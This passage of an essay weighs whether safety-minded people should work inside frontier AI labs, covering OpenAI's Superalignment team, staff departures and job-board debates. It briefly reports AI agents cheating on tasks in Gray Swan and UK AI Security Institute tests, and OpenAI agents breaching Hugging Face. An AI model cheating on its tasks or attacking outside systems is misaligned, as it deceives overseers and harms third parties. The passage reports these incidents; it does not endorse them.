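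Even employees who signed might be unable to sell their units, because they could sell only at sales that OpenAI organised, and OpenAI could exclude them. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him equity worth 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal helped make the practice public.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Company documents that later came out carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. A threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. OpenAI dropped the equity terms after the outcry, and Piper later said she was quite confident that it had released most former staff from the agreements.

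These agreements don't explain every silence. When asked in 2022, Karnofsky said he had not signed one. He may well have owed OpenAI confidentiality as a former director, but he was free to criticise it using public information. Several former employees also said they had never signed one.

### Was the team more than public relations?

LessWrong users argued most fiercely over whether Superalignment had ever been a serious effort. One commenter had been somewhat optimistic in 2023, but now thought that the team and its pledge "were just safety-washing and virtue signaling". The commenter believed that OpenAI would do alignment work only as long as it didn't slow the race for more powerful AI, and that the researchers had never had any power. The commenter was glad that they had resigned, because OpenAI could no longer pretend to be serious about alignment.

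Another user replied that OpenAI had factions, and that Sutskever and Leike's faction really wanted the team. Altman's side may have agreed because it wanted good publicity, or as part of an internal compromise. The user argued that if OpenAI had cared only about its image, it would have spent the money on lobbying and advertising rather than on a programme that appealed to readers of LessWrong, since the typical policymaker had never heard of superalignment. The user thought the safety faction might have won, and would probably have been in a much stronger position if the board had managed to keep Altman out.

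The first commenter was not persuaded, arguing that if one faction can drive out the other and cut its work, the remaining faction's motives are effectively the company's. The commenter added that a record of safety work could be useful publicity if governments later became frightened and considered nationalising or banning AGI research.

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board crisis, as one would expect if a real faction had lost power. But another source said the shortage had troubled the team from the start, when Sutskever was still chief scientist and nobody had tried to fire Altman. Both accounts can be true, and the safety faction seems to have been real but too weak, even before the crisis, to get the compute OpenAI had promised.

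The Superalignment team did produce some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The stronger model often did better than its supervisor, which suggests that imperfect human supervision might work better than feared. When he resigned, Leike also credited his team with early work on using AI to help evaluate AI and to interpret what happens inside it. Researchers at other companies can build on this work. Kahn's sources thought the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so the team could probably have achieved more than its published work shows.

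Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, is a useful witness because he revised his opinion in public. In 2022, while still working there, he defended the company against what he saw as misconceptions and argued that it had kept its capacity for alignment research after a group of staff left to found Anthropic. In December 2023, a month after the board crisis, he still thought OpenAI had become much better at explaining its approach to safety. In May 2024 he replaced that assessment because its tone no longer reflected his views. In March 2026 he added that many claims in his original defence were no longer true, and warned of OpenAI's leaders' "strong tendency to make misleading statements".

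Hilton still roughly stood by his May 2024 account of how accurate the defence had been when it was written, though he had become somewhat more negative. He did not say that he had been wrong about everything in 2022. His case suggests that a well-informed insider could reasonably have thought well of OpenAI in 2022, and that such a judgement can go out of date within two years.

### After Superalignment

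Some safety practices outlasted the team. In December 2023 OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and it published a revised version in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update, but he accused the company of quietly dropping an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in dangerous subjects. OpenAI also kept publishing safety reports with its major launches, though it released GPT-4.1 without one in the same week as the revised framework, saying the model was not a frontier model. Other teams were responsible for these practices, so they are better evidence for the value of safety staff in general than for the value of Superalignment.

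Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years, and the company split up his team. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He also thought OpenAI restricted what he could publish too tightly. But he told his colleagues that working there was an "incredibly high impact opportunity, now more than ever", and that they were wrong to expect serious consequences for speaking up. Brundage had been among the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return, so his criticism is hard to attribute to an old grudge against Altman.

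A departure like his is awkward for defenders of the inside strategy. A researcher who leaves can warn the public with an authority that no outsider has. Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage could describe OpenAI's priorities because they had worked under them. But each warning also discourages other careful people from joining, which could make the company worse unless its leaders would never have listened to such people anyway.

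David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 gave critics their most recent evidence. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He mainly criticized the company's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. This approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable, he wrote in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its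 safety measures.

Robinson's complaint closely resembles Leike's, though he made it more than two years later and had a different job. He described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years there, so presumably few of his colleagues remembered how the company worked before ChatGPT.

The security startup Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, and the worst model in 62.8%. The result counts against the idea that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety altogether.

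Rankings depend on the test, though. Earlier in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking exercises. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's three cheated in 11% to 14% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 8% to 9%. Gray Swan and the institute used different tasks and models, so their results don't show how much OpenAI improved in between. A model that rarely cheats may still have other dangerous faults. When a critic made that point about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agreed, but still thought the model was in some real sense better aligned than the one before it.

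Gray Swan's result also cannot show whether OpenAI's earlier safety staff deserve the credit. Their research may have helped, but so may the work of people who joined after they left, or a commercial need for agents that customers can trust. Several of those who left, including Leike, went to Anthropic, whose models did worse than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's tests but better in the British ones. Measuring what the earlier staff contributed would require comparing OpenAI's current models with the ones it would have built without them.

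## Whether to keep sending people to OpenAI

80,000 Hours influenced who applied to OpenAI through its job board, though it had no vote or researchers there. In July 2024, two months after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, a LessWrong user called Raemon proposed that the board stop listing any OpenAI jobs.

Raemon argued that EA organisations shouldn't give OpenAI free recruitment because it had been manipulative and reckless, citing the departures in May and the non-disparagement agreements. He accepted that a few people might still do good there. He thought they would need a plan for dealing with a difficult culture and the character to stick to it, and that a job board can't pick out such people from everyone who clicks on an advertisement. He wanted OpenAI to regain trust through a serious sacrifice, such as Altman really leaving, and didn't think an apology would be enough. He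 also doubted that Leike and Kokotajlo, whose resignations he cited, would want everyone else to quit.

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But he said his team listed jobs that might let someone work on an important problem, or build the skills to do so later, and that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the company. Since the news in May, the team had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety roles, a small share of the company's vacancies. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is better off if it succeeds. Raemon thought this was reasonable for the security jobs and focused on the safety ones.

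The cut was a real change, because as recently as February 2024 a writer at 80,000 Hours had said that working in AI labs could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles".

Raemon gave a 60% chance that one of the remaining vacancies, for an alignment researcher, was really capabilities work with some lip service to safety. He asked what evidence would make Barnes remove such a job. Barnes said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if OpenAI gave the team goals with less focus on safety. Without such evidence, he didn't expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be straightforward lies. Raemon replied that those descriptions deserved less trust than that, because OpenAI had already failed to give the Superalignment team its promised compute. Outsiders can apply Barnes's test, but anyone who took the job in July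 2024 would have worked there for about a year before the test gave a result.

### What a listing tells people

Several commenters thought readers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever Barnes intended, because 80,000 Hours exists to help people do good with their careers. One argued that disclaimers could even make a job more attractive, since readers would assume 80,000 Hours must have a very good reason to advertise something so dangerous.

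An earlier poll gives this some support. An EA Forum user asked people on Twitter whether they knew that the job board also listed jobs meant to build "career capital", the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone have an impact later. Of the 140 voters, 55% said they hadn't known and thought it was important. The voters were self-selected, so the poll is a poor guide to what most users of the job board believed.

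The user who ran the poll also raised a better objection. 80,000 Hours sometimes advertised jobs at harmful organisations because a recruit might improve them from the inside, but it explained this in its FAQ and not in the advertisements. Someone could take such a job without knowing that they were supposed to change anything, and help the organisation do what it was already doing. 80,000 Hours promised clearer labels, and by September 2023 the user considered the problem mostly solved. In August 2026 the user wrote that the job board was misleading again.

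Most of the compromises proposed in 2024 were warning labels. The job board then described OpenAI as a "leading AI research and product company" and added only that the company was in the news over its safety work. One commenter suggested saying that 80,000 Hours recommended these particular jobs and wouldn't necessarily recommend others at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drafted a much harsher label. It compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company to reduce the harm it does, and advised against taking any job at OpenAI outside security and safety.

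Another commenter proposed two lists, one of jobs at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a longer one, perhaps under a different name, of any jobs that might do good. The commenter would have dropped the idea if a survey had found that fewer than 10% of users saw a listing as an endorsement. An opponent thought that two lists would treat readers as unsophisticated, and that it was more honest to recommend the most useful jobs and say bluntly what was wrong with the employers. 80,000 Hours kept its OpenAI listings, but within about a month it had rewritten the labels, which now linked to concerns about how OpenAI treated its staff.

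The strongest argument for removing the safety jobs was that hardly anyone needed the job board to find them. OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, and a researcher good enough to improve its safety work would already know it was hiring. The security listings could still be useful, because a security engineer might not have thought of applying. The safety listings were most likely to sway people who already knew about OpenAI and were unsure whether to join. A defender of the listings accepted much of this, but thought that advertising the jobs did little harm if the right people already knew about them. That seems right for experienced researchers but less convincing for the newcomers 80,000 Hours also tries to reach.

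### Did the recruits speed up AI?

Many people had already gone to work at OpenAI, and the job board could only add to their number. In 2023 Greenblatt guessed that people with EA motives working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, which was more than most people he talked to believed. He didn't think their capabilities work was good in itself, but he thought their presence was probably good on net because they had gained influence and done safety research.

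That is true only if the influence and the research were worth more than the six months to three years of preparation time that the world lost. Greenblatt made his guess before the board crisis. Safety-minded staff have since lost much of their influence at OpenAI, and the world can't recover the lost time. Their research is still useful to other companies, but it now has to make up for more of that loss.

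*What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, describes one way safety staff made AI more powerful. In 2021 several of them worked on WebGPT, a project to let language models browse the internet, partly on the reasoning that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". The launch of ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI.

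Safety staff had also worked on the training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. The retrospective disputes this, citing an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred answers from a small model trained on ratings to those from a model more than 100 times larger.

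Some people in AI safety also defended faster progress directly, using the idea of an "overhang". If researchers hold AI back for a few years while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, they can use all the extra computing power at once when they start again, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react. On this argument, it is safer to make the easy improvements early. *What just happened?* criticizes people for using the argument to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, while assuming that something else would limit the pace. Altman also made the argument, but he later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have added to the computing power he had seemed worried about.

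Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that the whole movement of people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity had helped to create the companies it feared. He called these people "AI Doomers", a name he admitted was rude. Some of them had been among DeepMind's first investors, and their ideas had inspired OpenAI's founders. From 2015, EA leaders invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at EA conferences. Landau-Taylor recalled asking two prominent figures in 2013 whether warning people about powerful AI might encourage them to build it. Both thought this entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

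That memory bears on whether people could have foreseen the problem, though it is only one man's account of private conversations. Landau-Taylor also claimed that the movement had supplied a "substantial fraction" of the labs' top researchers, without giving a number or estimating how many would have gone there anyway. One of Landau-Taylor's readers on LessWrong doubted there had ever been a single safety plan that could fail.

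His essay also weakens the case that speeding up AI did any harm. He saw no reason to think a delay would help, because he believed American institutions were getting worse. If AGI were coming soon, he would want it even sooner. By that standard, three years of acceleration might even be welcome. An EA Forum reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* agreed with parts of the essay but thought slower progress would give people time to learn from smaller accidents. Greenblatt's estimate is bad news only for someone who accepts an argument like that reader's.

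### When a job inside is worth taking

Even if the recruits did harm as a group, one more person with a good plan might still do good. Two LessWrong writers, Ben and Lawrence, debated this in August 2024 in *Debate: Is it ethical to work at AI capabilities companies?* They assigned the sides at random and spent under two hours looking for the best arguments, so the positions they argued may not be their own.

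Ben, who had to defend taking such jobs, thought a concrete plan for averting a catastrophe would justify taking one, even if the plan had only a 10% chance of working. Someone might also rise through a bad organisation and then resign publicly when it did something especially wrong, or use a senior position to warn the public. He was much less comfortable with people staying just to keep power out of worse hands, pointing out that if half of an organisation's staff secretly oppose it, they are still doing half of its work.

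Lawrence replied that such cases hardly ever occur. He thought pay and status already drew too many people to the labs, and that commercial pressure turned much of their safety work into capabilities work. He would make an exception for researchers who needed secret models or huge amounts of computing power, had real freedom to choose their projects, and could resist money and peer pressure. But he doubted many such people existed. After questioning each other, he and Ben agreed that, of the thousands of people who had joined a lab citing safety, perhaps fewer than ten had been in any of the situations Ben described.

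They disagreed more about what could be done for the rest. Ben suggested that a recruit could publish their red lines in advance and meet three trusted outsiders every quarter, promising to resign if two of the three told them to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that a lab would hire them if they did. He also thought most safety researchers had better options elsewhere. Ben guessed that the labs employed about 200 safety and policy researchers and said there was nowhere near enough independent work for them all.

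A commenter thought that both had missed the main reason to join, which was to help the most careful company beat a less careful one. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first and later learned that it had been nowhere close. The comparison shows why a reasonable person might join a race, and how easily they might do so because they overestimated the competition.

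*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025) is more useful to someone with a job offer. Bilal Chughtai wrote it when he was about to join a lab's safety team. He thought that a researcher inside the right company had a shorter route to impact, because an outsider must persuade someone there to read their work and then use it. But he also thought that most of the promising lines of safety research had started elsewhere. He gave the example of Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned.

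Chughtai shared the worry that new employees absorb their colleagues' opinions, and added that owning the company's shares would make it harder to think clearly about its risks. Many more people wanted these jobs than the labs could hire, so the next candidate might be almost as good. He still accepted his offer. One reader thought he had underplayed the main reasons, money and status, but found it reasonable to want such a job even on altruistic grounds.

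### The move to Anthropic

Many people who gave up on OpenAI applied the same inside strategy to another company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes heavy investment in Anthropic as part of the AI safety community's plan in 2024. The community would use Anthropic to do research, pioneer voluntary safety commitments, and get a "seat at the table". One commenter objected that this had been the plan of one influential group, not of the whole field.

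The second part of *Have we already lost?* is gloomier. It estimates that by 2026 Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and concludes that the community no longer had much independent existence. Anthropic had also made its safety commitments much less strict than the original idea. Commenters called the loss of independence exaggerated. One pointed out that plenty of organisations outside Anthropic work on policy, forecasting and public opinion, though the claim was more plausible for technical research. *Have we already lost?* still answers no, partly because Anthropic now seemed more likely to take the lead and keep it.

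Some of the people who had shaped the investment in OpenAI made the same move. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, notes that Coefficient Giving lost its influential chief executive to Anthropic. That chief executive was Karnofsky, who had held the OpenAI board seat. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving the same funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Douglas thinks that jobs, money and status pull people towards working with the labs and away from criticising them in public. He has heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route into a lab.

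Anthropic's employees are also becoming major donors to AI safety. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute will find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work. If the comparison is right, these donations could give people at an AI company influence over charities, whereas the OpenAI grant was meant to give a charity influence over an AI company.

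In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, also gave up and left the industry, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that can improve itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that this time key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, public attention to AI risk surged, helped by AI companies' chief executives, who also called for a slowdown.

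Coxon's resignation is good evidence for Ben's argument that a well-timed exit can have a large effect. His colleagues' reaction also counts against a simple story of evaporative cooling, since at least some of those who stayed were just as worried. Benton took a different route and left Anthropic for METR, the independent evaluator, as he describes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thought Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

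### Bengio's call and a reply

A month later, Yoshua Bengio asked researchers at the labs to think honestly about whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be leading humanity to disaster. He admitted there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also described his own mistake, which was believing for years what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

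Bengio was recruiting as well as warning. He had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. But the alternative he offered also weakens Ben's 2024 claim that most safety researchers at the labs would have nowhere else to do useful work.

*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) is the best reply so far, though it doesn't mention him. Halberstadt argued that refusing a safety job wouldn't slow OpenAI down, because an equally talented engineer who didn't care about human extinction would take it. That engineer would be happy to patch the current model's faults, while someone worried about extinction could push for research that might still work on much more powerful systems. They could also argue with managers, and if they resigned, people would listen to them more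 than if they had never joined. Like Ben, Halberstadt wanted recruits to publish their red lines before they started.

A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from this argument. If an equally good person will fill the job, a researcher who cares about extinction is free to join a group like METR, which needs people with that concern and struggles to find them. The commenter didn't believe safety staff were so easy to replace, and said labs sometimes left these jobs empty or filled them with weaker candidates. In that case, joining adds more to a lab's safety work, but the lab also loses something when a researcher stays away.

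Halberstadt replied that he was writing for people whose alternative was an ordinary programming job, and that anyone with a better safety job outside the labs should take it. He and Bengio therefore have much less to disagree about. Bengio was writing to experienced researchers, many of whom could probably find safety work elsewhere. Halberstadt's argument is strongest for an engineer who can't find such work, but that engineer may have little say over what they work on. Chughtai expected most people who joined a lab to spend their time speeding up projects that others had already chosen.
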